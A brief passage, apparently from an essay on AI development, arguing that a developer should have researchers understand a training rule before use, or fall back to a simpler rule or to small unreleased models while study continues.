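The developer therefore has a strong case for requiring some of its researchers to understand the rule before using it. If the rule is too complicated for them to learn, the developer could try a simpler one, which might produce a less capable model, or limit the original rule to small models that it doesn't release while the researchers keep studying it.
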